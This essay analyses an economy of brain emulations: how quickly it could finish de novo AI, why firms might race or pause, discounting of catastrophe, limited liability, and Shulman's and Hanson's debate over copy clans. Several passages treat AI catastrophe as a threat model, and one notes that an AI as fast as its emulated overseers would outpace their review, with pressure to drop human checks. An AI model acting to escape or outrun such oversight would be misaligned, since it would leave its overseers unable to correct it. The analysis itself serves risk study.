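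Copying would at first raise the number of engineers who could usefully work together, because copies of one engineer already share a vocabulary and working habits. But they would also tend to have the same ideas and miss the same mistakes. Trammell makes this point about copies of AI models, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A laboratory of emulations would therefore benefit from copying many different people, and once it had copied the best few hundred, each further copy would probably add less.

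Smarter researchers might speed up AI research even if adding more researchers would not. Hanson allows that engineers could soon modify emulations to be somewhat more intelligent, at most doubling their IQ. McCluskey thinks this alone could more than double the pace of AI research. He cites an estimate by the economist Garrett Jones that raising intelligence by 40 IQ points makes a country about 50 per cent more productive, and he presumes that AI research depends on intelligence more than driving a truck does. McCluskey put the chance that Hanson was basically right about the timing of de novo AI at about 15 per cent, given Hanson's other assumptions about emulations. In his review of *The Age of Em* (2016), he listed the assumption that many subjective centuries would pass before AI arrived as one of the book's most uncertain.

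### Waiting for experiments

A fast researcher still has to wait for results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If a training run took three months, a researcher running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 250 subjective years for it.

Suppose human researchers spend a share w of their time waiting for experiments. If emulation makes thinking s times faster and better computers make experiments e times faster, then

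overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − w)/s + w/e)

If human researchers spend a tenth of their time waiting for experiments, then thinking 1,000 times faster without speeding up the experiments makes research only about ten times faster. The 150 years of work would take 15 years. If they spend half their time waiting but experiments also run 100 times faster, research speeds up about 180 times and the work would take about ten months, which happens to match Hanson's figure.

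More computers would let a laboratory run more experiments side by side. But many of the calculations in a training run have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and Trammell points out that only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten the time that sequence takes. An emulation economy would have strong reasons to build such chips anyway, since its fastest workers would need them. The same engineering would probably speed up training too, though perhaps not to the same degree, because a training run moves data differently from a brain model.

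Researchers and experiments would also compete for hardware. An emulation would spend most of its wage on the computer it runs on, so a laboratory could either employ one more researcher or use that computer for experiments.

How much a laboratory gains by adding researchers but no computers depends on how well thinking can replace testing. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory spends efficiently, 1 per cent more of an input raises research effort by 1 per cent times that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If that share stayed the same, a thousand times as many researchers with the same computers would supply only ten times the effort, since the cube root of 1,000 is 10. Under Hanson's square-root rule, the speed-up would then be about threefold.

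The share might not stay the same. Extra researchers would be worth more than this if emulations could predict the results of most experiments by careful thought, but they would soon be worth almost nothing if each new idea needed its own large test. Cunningham and colleagues found only one attempt to measure this from companies' choices between staff and computers, and they report that it was inconclusive. An economy that adds computers along with researchers avoids the worst of the problem, but its laboratories can then expand only as fast as it makes chips.

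### Where the three centuries came from

The estimate of two to four centuries comes from Hanson asking AI researchers he met how far their own branch had moved towards human-level ability over the past twenty years. If the answer is 5 to 10 per cent, the whole distance takes 200 to 400 years at the same rate. Hanson had first made this guess himself in *AI Progress Estimate*, based mainly on his own area, reasoning with probabilities. He saw no noticeable acceleration.

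He then collected about 15 answers between 2012 and 2017. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists them in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). Melanie Mitchell put progress in analogical reasoning at 5 per cent, Claire Cardie put progress in natural language processing at 20 per cent, and an answer on robotic grasping was below 1 per cent. Computers had passed human level long before in one field, constraint satisfaction, which deals with problems such as timetabling.

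In 2016, AI Impacts ran a larger survey, which put a similar question to machine learning researchers and got 107 usable answers. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates the answers to both surveys from 2020. The median time to human-level AI is 372 years in Hanson's survey and 36 years in the larger one. Within the larger survey, the median was 142 years among respondents with at least twenty years in their field, of whom there were only eight, and 24 years among those with less than ten.

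Experience may explain part of the gap. Hanson wanted people who had watched a field for two decades, because they would have seen several waves of enthusiasm. But if most of the progress was recent, averaging over twenty years underestimates the pace of future progress. Two thirds of the respondents in the larger survey said progress was speeding up. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggested that Hanson's small sample might have happened to draw on slow fields, or on researchers who are hard to impress.

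McCluskey raised a deeper problem with Hanson's use of the median branch of AI. Hanson chose the median because he thought human-level AI would need human-level ability in most branches. That works if the branches are tasks, such as vision or language, but many of them are methods, and one good method can make the others obsolete. Large language models have since done something close to this. They translate, answer questions, write programs and solve analogies, which in 2012 were separate fields with their own techniques.

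At Cardie's rate, language processing would have needed another 80 years from 2013. By April 2026, according to Anthropic figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, one of the company's language models made better decisions about AI research than human researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons. Robots still lag well behind people at many manual tasks, so the slowest fields in Hanson's survey may still delay the rest. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI could improve quickly at work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, but slowly at messier work. Even so, an average taken before 2016 is no longer a reasonable estimate of how much work remains.

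Recent forecasts give much earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought forward by about 1.5 years its median dates for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. FutureSearch, which tracks such predictions, found that everyone on its list who changed their date between January and April 2026 chose an earlier one. Most changes during 2025 were to later dates, so forecasters revise their dates with the news and may push them later again.

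After the release of GPT-3, Hanson still guessed in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that emulations were slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put AI at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* uses his survey as an example of forecasting from past capabilities. The alternative is to estimate how hard each task should be to automate from the resources a brain uses and the data available for training. Such a forecast could predict a jump even after twenty years of slow progress.

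### The same sum with less work left

If de novo AI is 15 years away at the old human pace when emulations arrive, then by Hanson's method it will take one doubling instead of ten. If it is five years away, it will take a third of a doubling.

| Work left at the old pace | Doublings left | Time at one doubling a month | Time at one doubling a year | Subjective time at 1,000 times human speed, with monthly doubling |
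|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 years | 10 | 10 months | 10 years | 830 years |
| 15 years | 1 | 1 month | 1 year | 83 years |
| 5 years | 1/3 | 10 days | 4 months | 28 years |

In a hard-AI world, progress has stalled, so we can't use its earlier pace to estimate a date. If we know nothing else about an open problem, one rough rule is to expect it to stay open for about as long as it already has. AI became a field in 1956, so if the problem were still unsolved in 2056, we would expect it to take another century of work at human speed. That is 6.7 doublings of the economy, or just under seven months if it doubles every month. The rule also gives about a 13 per cent chance that 15 years of work or less remain, and about a 5 per cent chance that five years or less remain.

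A month or ten days is therefore possible in a hard-AI world, but only if somebody found the missing idea shortly before emulations arrived. If the emulations had to find it themselves, the short final stage would come after a search of unknown length. The search could go faster than Hanson's method suggests, because fast emulations could do a lot of thinking even if factories grew slowly. It could also go slower if the idea depended on experiments with living brains, which run at biological speed.

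In a restrained world, people stopped when they were close to building de novo AI, so five years or less is a natural estimate of the work left. Fifteen years would fit a ban that came early, before developers had the main methods. Even an economy that doubled only once a year would do five years' work in four months, so it matters little here whether Hanson is right about monthly doubling.

These short figures leave out growth in research effort. People who forecast in the 2020s that AI is five years away usually assume that developers will keep increasing their effort. If developers tripled it every year, it would grow 243-fold in five years. An emulation economy that kept giving AI research the same share of its resources would need eight doublings to match that, which would take eight months instead of ten days. Tripling every year for 15 years would multiply the effort by 14 million,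 which would take 24 doublings to match. Few people expect effort to keep tripling for that long, so a 15-year forecast is probably based on slower growth in later years.

An emulation economy could also raise the effort much faster than its output grew, by copying AI researchers and moving hardware to them. Suppose effort jumps by a factor F and stays there. In the model above, the time needed to improve algorithms by a factor M is

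t = (M^β − 1) / (β·g·F^λ)

where g is the rate at which algorithms were improving before the jump. With λ and β both at 0.5, efficiency tripling each year beforehand, and a millionfold jump in effort, five years' worth of improvement takes about ten days. Fifteen years' worth takes nearly seven years, because improvements become harder to find and the effort no longer grows to make up for it. With a thousandfold jump, the five years' worth takes ten months. The formula covers algorithms only. Training computers have also grown four to five times a year since 2010, and the emulation economy would have to supply that growth as well.

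AI systems that already existed would help with the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their best estimate for the period since early 2025 is about 9 per cent, which they think is too high for that period, though the effect is growing. A restrained world might have stopped just below or just above that threshold. If it stopped above, whoever resumed the work would need emulations only to get started.

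A group that broke the ban could not draw on the whole economy. Suppose it had a thousandth as many researchers as the field had before the ban, all running at 1,000 times human speed. If Hanson's square root applies only to the number of researchers, the group would progress about 32 times faster than the field did and finish five years of work in two months. That assumes its experiments also run 1,000 times faster. If a tenth of the original five years went on experiments that run no faster for the group, those alone would take six months.

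## What would a firm gain by hurrying and lose by waiting?

An emulation economy could quickly finish the remaining work on de novo AI if its firms paid for it. Whether a firm would pay depends on how much it could earn before rivals copied its AI and how far it would fall behind if it waited.

### An AI that needs a tenth less hardware

Shulman (2010) pointed out in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that once wages are at subsistence, a new line of emulations with only a modest productivity edge could outbid the others for computers, and those who lived on wages could no longer afford to exist. He was writing about improved emulations, but an AI that did the same work on less hardware would have the same effect.

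Suppose emulations do all the bookkeeping in a region for $100 million a month, which just covers their running costs. A firm develops an AI that does the same work with 10 per cent less hardware, energy and space, so its costs are $90 million. While no other firm has the AI, the firm can charge slightly under $100 million, win all the business and make about $10 million a month in profit. Once rivals have copied the AI, they undercut one another until the price falls to $90 million. The firm then makes no profit, and customers save $10 million a month.

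The firm could also use its advantage to grow. *The Age of Em* estimates that emulations will spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting their hardware. If a machine earns $2 an hour from an emulation's work, then $1 pays for energy and cooling and $1 goes to the machine's owner. With the AI, the same machine does 1/0.9, or 1.11, times as much work and earns $2.22. Energy and cooling still cost $1, so the owner receives $1.22, 22 per cent more than before. An owner who reinvests everything and used to double in size every month now doubles every 25 days. After ten months, it is 4.7 times as large as a rival that started at the same size and never got the AI. This only works while the firm is too small to push down the price of what it sells.

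Emulations' wages might not fall all the way to subsistence. Hanson expects nearly all wages to be within a factor of four of running costs once about 1,000 people have been scanned and engineers have about 1,000 useful ways to adjust the copies. Higher wages give firms more reason to develop AI. If emulated bookkeepers earn four times what they cost to run, even an AI that needs twice an emulation's hardware can undercut them. But the emulations can accept lower wages, so the AI will replace them permanently only if it costs less than they do at subsistence.

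### Copying the winner

Suppose the firm has spent $30 million on research by the day it starts selling. If the economy doubles every month and bookkeeping grows with it, the firm earns $10 million in the first month, $20 million in the second and $40 million in the third. Its investors could have doubled their money every month elsewhere, so each of those sums is worth $10 million on the day of launch. The firm needs three months without competition to recover its costs. If rivals copy the AI within a week, the firm recovers about $2.5 million.

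A week is 19 subjective years at 1,000 times human speed, which gives rivals plenty of time to study what the AI produces and work out its methods. They could also steal the AI's file. Shulman expects stronger incentives to pirate emulations than there have been to pirate any software, because emulation labour would be a much larger part of business costs than any program is now. Hanson warned in 1994 that an emulation who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies working as slaves, so emulations would guard themselves closely. They would have less personal reason to guard an AI that belonged to their employer.

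According to the economics textbook CORE Econ, knowledge is costly to produce, but any number of people can use it once it exists, so innovating firms can't capture all the benefits they create and may invest too little. Large firms can make this worse. Cabral and Polak (2012) give the example of Microsoft, whose Excel owed much to Lotus 1-2-3 and whose PowerPoint drew on earlier programs such as Harvard Graphics. Customers benefited, but such imitation may give other firms less reason to innovate.

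A firm can protect its AI by keeping it on its own machines and selling only the work it does. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) is an exchange between Shulman, Hanson and others about the first firm to make cheap emulations. Shulman argued that the firm should keep its design secret and keep improving it, because selling the design would mean losing control of it. Hanson replied that a firm that keeps a product for itself gives up what others would pay for it, and that conglomerates usually do worse than smaller, specialised firms. His reply is sound if a firm can rent out its AI without revealing how it works. If renting reveals the design, the income soon disappears and secrecy pays better, though secrecy also makes the AI harder for outsiders to check.

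Other arrangements could preserve the reward for inventing. A clan whose copies all shared one aim might keep a secret without help from the courts. *The Age of Em* suggests protecting patents with liability rules instead of property rules, so that anyone could use an invention but would owe the inventor a payment. That would give firms a financial reason to do the research even if copying were easy.

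Quick copying also makes it cheaper to come second. If rivals can imitate the bookkeeping AI in a week, a firm that lets another develop it first gives up $2.5 million in profit but saves $30 million in research costs. Every firm might then wait for another to pay. Firms have the most reason to hurry when a lead would last several months, or when so little work remains that even a short lead would pay for it. In a restrained world, the last step might cost $2 million instead of $30 million, and the $2.5 million from a week's lead would cover it.

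### Could emulations keep their jobs?

The bookkeeping example assumes that AI will be cheaper than emulations. Hanson argues in *Can Human-Like Software Win?* that this is less obvious than most people think. Human workers lose ground to computers partly because their brains run on biological hardware that hardly improves. Emulation moves the brain's software onto the same machines that run other software, so competition between the two depends only on which software is better at each task.

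Hanson objects to the usual argument that artificial software would win because it has fewer biases, better memory and a design that is easier to change. He says ordinary programs already have these advantages. In informal polls of his Twitter followers in August 2017, only about a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to familiar kinds of software. Most of those who expected it to lose thought it would lose to kinds nobody had invented yet. A new kind would start with little investment behind it, while human-like software already fits our languages, firms and laws.

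The polls measured what his followers believed, so they are weak evidence about which software would win. His point about past investment has also become weaker since 2017. Language models learn from human writing, so they could take up office work and programming without anyone redesigning the office around them.

Hanson makes a stronger argument that an old technology survives if the new one's average advantage is small compared with how much that advantage varies between uses. People still walk and build with wood, although cars and steel are better for many purposes. Suppose an AI typically needs 10 per cent less hardware than an emulation, but the ratio varies between tasks by about a factor of two in either direction. If the variation follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the AI is cheaper for 56 per cent of tasks and emulations for the other 44 per cent. To be cheaper for 95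 per cent of tasks, the AI would typically have to need less than a third of the hardware. If machines were typically 1,000 times cheaper than biological humans, the same variation would leave humans almost no work.

On this view, AI replaces emulations task by task, much as machines take over human jobs in Hanson's growth model, so the race has no single endpoint. A firm that pauses work on a bookkeeping AI loses the profits from that trade, but it may still be early with an AI for planning deliveries.

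Emulations would also be getting cheaper. *The Age of Em* estimates that using copies that last only a working day cuts costs by a factor of two or three, far more than the 10 per cent in the example. Low wages would make programmers cheap compared with computers, so firms could afford to have them make all software more efficient, including the emulations. A reader of *Can Human-Like Software Win?* suggested removing whatever a job doesn't need, such as a helpline worker's sensitivity to insults. Hanson assumes that engineers will understand brains too poorly to make more than limited adjustments. If they could remove large parts of an emulation, the result would be harder for AI to undercut, but also closer to being de novo AI.

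The argument fails if one system can suddenly do most tasks better than anything else. Hanson considers this very unlikely, because it would take a single advance far larger than any in the history of computer science. His expectation is reasonable for a hard-AI world, where progress is slow and comes in many small pieces. But a restrained world might start with systems that already do many tasks nearly as well as people. Finishing one of them could give its owner an advantage across much of the economy at once, so firms would be in something much more like a race.

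### The price of a month

If money invested elsewhere doubles every month, a payment that arrives three months late must be eight times as large to be worth the same. With slower growth, the increase needed to make up for the delay is much smaller.

| Delay | Economy doubles every month | Every 4 months | Every year | Every 15 years, as now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 times | 1.19 times | 1.06 times | 1.004 times |
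| 3 months | 8 times | 1.7 times | 1.19 times | 1.01 times |
| 1 year | 4,096 times | 8 times | 2 times | 1.05 times |

These multiples exaggerate the cost of delaying an AI, because the market for it is growing too. If the bookkeeping firm launches three months late, the market is eight times as large by then, and so are the firm's profits. Discounted back to the original launch date, three months without competition are still worth $30 million. Delay costs the firm money if rivals will have their own version by a certain date no matter when the firm launches. Each month of waiting then loses the firm a month of exclusive profit, worth $10 million. The cost of delay therefore depends more on how close the rivals are than on the interest rate.

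Stopping the whole firm does much more damage. Suppose two equal firms share a market, and one stops growing while the other doubles every month. The first firm's share falls from a half to a third after one month, a fifth after two and a ninth after three. When it starts growing again at its old rate, it keeps pace with its rival but doesn't win back what it lost. If the economy doubles once a year, a month's stop only reduces the share from 50 to 49 per cent.

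Idle equipment makes waiting more expensive. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects firms in a fast-growing economy to build less durable machines, and a machine built to last three months would lose a third of its life in a one-month stop. He also expects low mark-ups, which would leave firms with little spare income to cover their expenses while they waited.

However, a firm that is worried about its AI can pause that project and keep everything else running. Suppose the project uses 1 per cent of the firm's machines, and they stand idle for a month. If the firm and its rival both start at 100, the rival doubles to 200 while the firm reaches 199. If the firm rents the machines out instead, it ends the month as large as its rival.

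The remaining danger is that the rival finishes its own AI first. With the 10 per cent saving in hardware, a rival with a one-month lead grows 2.33 times in that month while the cautious firm doubles, and the cautious firm's share falls from 50 to 46 per cent. If the cautious firm takes three months to catch up, its share falls to 39 per cent. If it can copy the AI in a week, it keeps 49 per cent. An AI that needed half the hardware would triple the return on each machine, and a one-month lead could then reduce the cautious firm's share to 20 per cent, provided that the rival could buy computers fast enough and its prices did not fall.

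All these shares are based on the assumption that firms grow only by reinvesting what they earn. In the 2008 exchange, James Miller pointed out that a firm with a worse design could raise as much money as it liked if investors expected it to profit in the long run. A firm that paused could therefore borrow to catch up. Shulman answered that lenders would need to trust that courts could make the borrower repay.

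Managers might also misjudge how much they would lose by waiting. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) describes many studies in which people systematically underestimate exponential growth. If the economy doubled every month, someone who assumed it grew by the same amount each month would think a year's delay meant missing 13-fold growth, when the true figure is 4,096-fold. Emulations might share this bias, which would make them more willing to pause. But an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 83 subjective years while the economy doubled, so it would see growth of only about 0.8 per cent a year, which is slower than growth today. Firms would also have accountants to calculate the loss.

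### Interest rates and catastrophe

At a doubling a month, a firm would weigh $4,096 of damage a year from now the same as $1 of damage today. Firms would therefore ignore some disasters more than a few months away, but not the worst ones.

*AGI and the EMH*, an essay on how financial markets would react to advanced AI, sets out the standard formula for the real interest rate:

r = ρ + σg

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later, including the chance that they die first, g is the growth rate of each saver's own consumption, and σ measures how much people care about keeping their consumption even over time. When people expect to be much richer later, they value an extra dollar later less than an extra dollar now, so they lend only at a high interest rate. Emulations on subsistence wages don't get richer, so in an emulation economy the formula describes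 the owners of capital.

If σ is 1 and ρ is close to zero, the interest rate equals the growth rate. An accident that would destroy a $1 billion data centre a year from now then has a present cost of about $244,000, and the firm won't pay more than that to prevent it. But suppose an AI might destroy everything the firm owns. If the firm grows with the economy, it will own 4,096 times as much in a year. Discounting divides the loss by 4,096, so it equals everything the firm owns today. In general, a chance p of losing everything at time t has a present cost of

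p × W × e^((g − r)t)

where W is the firm's present wealth. When r equals g, the date makes no difference.

With σ at 2, the interest rate would be twice the growth rate, and by this formula the loss would halve with every month of delay. But interest rates reflect the value of small changes in wealth. Future dollars are discounted so heavily because a rich owner doesn't much miss one dollar out of a million. An owner who loses everything, though, also loses the dollars that mattered most. Discounting at the market rate therefore understates how much such an owner would pay to avoid ruin.

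Impatience is a more serious problem, because fast emulations might measure it in subjective time. Suppose an emulation runs 1,000 times as fast as a human and discounts the future by 2 per cent per subjective year. It would give an event one calendar month away about a fifth of the weight it would give the same event now. It would give an event a calendar year away almost no weight, even if that event would destroy everything. Hanson noted in 1994 that interest rates would seem smaller to fast minds, so saving would appeal to them less. If investments return only 0.8 per cent per subjective year, an emulation this impatient would spend its capital instead of investing it. Over time, most firms would belong to more patient owners, or to owners who ran slowly enough to think in calendar years.

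Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, concludes that philosophers have been right to reject three of the four reasons economists give for governments to discount future benefits at market interest rates. A firm doesn't need to justify using the market rate, because it has to pay that rate whether or not it is fair to future people. A regulator could reasonably discount future harms at a lower rate.

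Growth might also make people more careful. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay, describes a theory in which the risk of human extinction rises as dangerous technologies spread, then falls as rich societies choose safety over further growth. But the number of emulations would grow as fast as total income, so most of them would not get richer. Any extra demand for safety would therefore have to come from the owners of capital.

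### Who pays when it goes wrong

A firm can value its own future correctly and still take risks that are far too large for society. Suppose it is worth $1 billion in an economy worth $100 billion. Hurrying would earn it $30 million but add a 1 per cent chance of destroying everything. The firm's expected loss is $10 million, so it hurries, even though everyone else's expected loss is $990 million. For the same $30 million, the firm would accept a risk of up to 3 per cent, while somebody who owned the entire economy would accept only 0.03 per cent.

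Caution is less worthwhile when rivals are taking the same gamble, because a careful firm gives up its profit to protect a future that others may destroy anyway. If other firms' projects already carry a 10 per cent chance each month of ending everything, the chance that anything will be left after three months is only 73 per cent.

Limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they put into it, encourages firms to hurry when the possible accident is one the economy would survive. Suppose a rushed AI has a 2 per cent chance of wrecking $5 billion of other people's computers, so the expected damage is $100 million. If the firm sets up a separate company for the project with $200 million in it, the owners' expected loss is only $4 million, and they hurry to earn the $30 million. Making the parent firm liable would not be enough, because it has only $1 billion to lose,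 and its expected loss of $20 million would still be less than the gain. If the law made the firm insure against the whole $5 billion, a fair premium would be $100 million, and the firm would wait. *The Age of Em* predicts that copy clans will share liability for their members, which would give courts more wealth to draw on for damages.

Borrowing can have a similar effect. In the 2008 exchange, Shulman imagined a firm that promises absurdly high interest on loans it secretly uses to build up its own intelligence. Its creditors would lose their money if it failed, and if it succeeded it would be too powerful for them to make it pay. Lenders who foresaw this would refuse, so the plan only works if they don't know what the money is for.

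Competition can push firms to use dangerous methods that nobody wants. Shulman expects this to happen with changes to emulations that raise output but also the risk of insanity or altered values. If the changes work most of the time, firms that refuse them can't cover their costs. An AI that was cheaper but less well understood would put firms under the same pressure. *The Age of Em* predicts that hostile takeovers will have more support than they do now, so a firm that gave up profits to protect outsiders could be taken over.

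Competition removes some firms that gamble too much. In a note to his 1994 essay, Hanson suggested that evolution should favour emulations who care about the ratio by which their wealth grows or shrinks in each short period. Such an emulation will take many risks but won't bet everything, since no gain can make up for wealth falling to zero. This selection gives little protection here. A firm that takes a 1 per cent chance of its own ruin every month has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten months, which might be most of the emulation era. If the gamble would destroy everyone, careful firms don't outlive reckless ones, so competition can't favour them.

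### Thinking time and calendar time

A firm of fast emulations can think for a long time while losing little market share. Ten subjective years at 1,000 times human speed take 3.65 calendar days. If the economy doubles every month, it grows by 8.7 per cent in that time, and if it doubles every year, by only 0.7 per cent. If human firms stopped for ten years today, the world economy would grow by about 59 per cent in the meantime. Pausing to solve a problem that careful thought can solve therefore sets a firm back much less in an emulation economy, even a very fast-growing one.

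The firm would still have to pay for the thinking, since a hundred safety researchers running at 1,000 times human speed use as much hardware as 100,000 at human speed. The researchers would also age quickly in calendar time. *The Age of Em* predicts that minds will become too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries, which at this speed is a few calendar months, so a year-long investigation would need several generations of researchers.

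If a firm pauses for a month to check its AI, it also gives a rival's emulations 83 subjective years to finish their own. Once the AI runs on similar hardware, it can be as fast as the emulations overseeing it. They would then have no more time to notice a mistake, relative to the AI's speed, than humans have when overseeing an AI that runs at human speed.

Fast researchers would still have to wait for experiments, so a laboratory might be tempted to replace some tests with reasoning. That would be dangerous with a new kind of AI, because even very long reasoning can rest on a wrong assumption that a single test would have exposed.

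A safety check might require 20 subjective years of analysis, a month of training runs and tests, and two weeks of review by human officials. Emulations would finish the analysis in about a week, so the whole check would take 51 days. If the economy doubles every month, it would reach 3.2 times its starting size by then. Cutting the analysis in half would save less than four days. Dropping the human review would save 14 days, and the economy would reach only 2.3 times its starting size before the check ended. The emulations in charge would experience those two weeks as 38 years of waiting, so they would be under strong pressure to do the review themselves.

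## Would clans of copies race harder than firms?

A firm's staff can quit, sell its secrets or refuse orders, and its owners spend money guarding against this. A copy clan might avoid most of that cost because its members start with the same memories and wishes. Shulman calls such a clan a superorganism if its members also accept being deleted for the group's aims. He argues that superorganisms would probably make up most of the population of an unregulated emulation economy. A few very large groups might then race to build de novo AI.

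### Shulman's argument

People's output varies a lot with tiredness, distraction and boredom. Shulman suggests saving an emulation's state regularly, finding the moment when it worked best, and starting a copy from that moment whenever a short task comes up. After the task, the controller deletes the copy and gives its hardware to a fresh one. If the job requires reading a long contract first, one copy reads it, and the controller saves that copy and starts the others from its saved state. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. But it requires deleting enormous numbers of copies, and emulations who cared about their own survival would try to escape.

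Copying the best hour raises output only once, but better education could keep raising it. A clan could put thousands of copies of one member through different courses, test them all, build the next round from the best and delete the rest. If the scores had a standard deviation of 2 per cent, the best of a thousand copies would score about 6 per cent above the average, though part of that would be luck. Some of the teaching methods a clan found would work on anyone, but the more that worked only on the mind it had tested, the further it could pull ahead of its rivals.

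The clan could also test one saved emulation's loyalty with staged temptations and direct inspection of the running software, then make any number of copies with the same loyalties. Experience would gradually change the copies, so the clan would replace each one after a limited time. *The Age of Em* adds that emulations would sometimes agree to enter simulations they couldn't distinguish from reality, so an emulation offered a bribe by a rival would have to suspect a test.

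Loyal copies would also protect the clan's investment in training without help from the courts. They would voluntarily limit their numbers to keep their wages above subsistence, and the clan could spend the profit on more research. Emulations who refused deletion would have none of these advantages, and once their wages fell to subsistence, such clans could outbid them for computers.

Shulman doesn't think this requires unusual people. He cites a 2009 survey of philosophers on whether a traveller survives if a machine destroys his body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards survival, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death, especially if other copies could carry on their projects. An emulation who cared only about her own future selves would still have a reason to make them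 loyal to one another. If she is about to become two copies and cares equally about both, she will want each to care about the other.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are harder to secure and less useful than Shulman supposes. Successful species and organisations often enforce loyalty on a small scale, within a body or a team, but have much less of it across a species or a nation. This pattern comes from creatures that couldn't copy or inspect minds, so it is only moderate evidence about clans that could do both.

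His objection about specialisation is more damaging. If a clan keeps returning to one saved mind, it loses what its copies learn on the job. If it lets some copies become surgeons and others chip designers, it may have no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind, and their values may drift apart along with their skills. The copy that is best on average across many jobs may be much worse at each one than a specialist.

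In *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson estimates that the best of 10 billion people at a given task is four to five times as productive as the median person. By that estimate, a clan copied from a brilliant programmer who was only an average lawyer would have to become at least four times as productive at law to compete with the clan of the best lawyer. Copying the programmer at their most productive hour would not close the gap if the lawyer's clan did the same.

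Most clans probably could do the same. Hanson argues that property, contracts and trade would deliver most of the gains Shulman describes. Before copying, an emulation could agree that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Farmers have long lived under a similar threat, starvation, without being devoted to a superorganism. In *The Age of Em*, he expects emulations to see the end of a short-lived copy as a choice not to remember something. An economy of emulations who think this way could use copies that last an hour without demanding much self-sacrifice.

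Clans would also need property rights to stop outsiders from stealing or enslaving their copies. Once courts existed to enforce those rights, clans could easily use them internally too. Hanson adds that evolution has already adapted human minds to working in loyal teams, so making people more loyal might make them less mentally agile. He concedes only that organisations might become somewhat larger, and that copies of one intensely trained worker would find it a little easier to cooperate.

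### Would a few groups dominate?

The best clan at a task would have only a small lead over the next. Hanson estimates it would be just over 3 per cent more productive than the second best and 5 per cent more than the third. He notes that the gaps would be wider if exceptional talent is more common than a bell curve implies. Over an 11-year period, for example, each of the five richest people on Earth was about 10 per cent richer than the next.

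Suppose two clans start at the same size, own their machines and reinvest everything. Each of the weaker clan's machines earns $2 an hour, of which $1 pays for energy and cooling. The stronger clan is 3 per cent more productive, so it earns $2.06 per machine-hour and keeps $1.06, which lets it grow 6 per cent faster. If the weaker clan doubles every month, the stronger one is only about 1.5 times as large after ten months. If the weaker clan doubles every year, the stronger one is 9 per cent larger after two years.

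A clan that was twice as productive as its rivals would keep $3 an hour and grow three times as fast. After those two years it would be 16 times their size. In the economy that doubles monthly, it would be a million times their size after ten months, if it could buy enough hardware. The clan would dominate if its advantage lasted, but any clan whose members accepted short lives could copy the method of the best hour soon after hearing of it. A few groups could dominate only if they had advantages that rivals couldn't imitate, such as training methods that work on only one mind.

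Large clans would find these methods more easily, because an experiment costs the same however many workers later benefit from it. *The Age of Em* predicts that about 1,000 clans would earn most of the wages. If 1,000 clans equally shared enough hardware for a billion workers at human speed, each would have a million workers. A clan with a 3 per cent wage premium could run another 30,000 on the surplus, enough to put 1,000 copies through a course at 30 times human speed. A one-year course would take 12 days. A clan a hundredth of the size with the same premium could afford only ten copies.

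Self-sacrifice would affect how clans spent that money. Hanson calculates that the best workers could instead take about 20 extra minutes of leisure a day, though he admits it isn't obvious what they would choose. A superorganism would take only the breaks that kept its members productive and spend the rest on growth.

How large such a group could become depends on what limits the size of organisations today. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that conflicts of interest among workers and managers do much to limit the size of firms, and that copies of one AI would avoid them. Rohin Shah replied that in the large companies where he had worked, he agreed with the company's aims but had difficulty understanding a huge and complicated plan. He later came to think that conflicts of interest were the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson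 had claimed that other factors also matter and Dai couldn't find where Hanson had named them.

*What fully automated firms will look like* also predicts much larger firms, but suggests that one firm might not absorb the whole economy. A firm's internal plans need a regular check against profits and losses, and a firm that grows too large can lose touch with what customers want. The essay claims only 25 per cent confidence in its overall picture. In an emulation economy, nepotism would give employers a further reason to keep clans apart. *The Age of Em* expects nepotism within clans to be a worse problem than family nepotism is today, and to require strong policies against it.

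Many strong clans, each leading in a few trades, therefore seem more likely than a handful that lead in everything. This could be wrong mainly if training methods that suit only one mind keep building on one another for many rounds, because an early lead would then grow.

### Bigger rivals, fewer leaks

If a few groups did dominate, they could put far more effort into a single AI project. In the example above, each of the 1,000 clans could use its surplus to run 30 researchers at 1,000 times human speed. One group with all 1,000 surpluses could run 30,000. If progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, that group's project would go about 32 times as fast as a single clan's. The clans would not all try the same ideas, so their projects together would make up part of the difference.

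The same group would have less reason to hurry, since no small rival could catch it quickly. It would also suffer more of the damage from an accident. The $1 billion firm in the earlier example would accept a 3 per cent chance of destroying everything, but a group that owned half the economy would accept only 0.06 per cent if it valued its future in the same way. A group whose members don't mind deletion might value its future less and accept a higher risk.

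Two equally strong groups would be in a worse position, because neither could pause safely and both could afford a large project. Ordinary differences in talent would give neither much of a lead. If the second-best clan needed ten months to finish an AI, a clan that worked 3 per cent faster would finish about nine days earlier.

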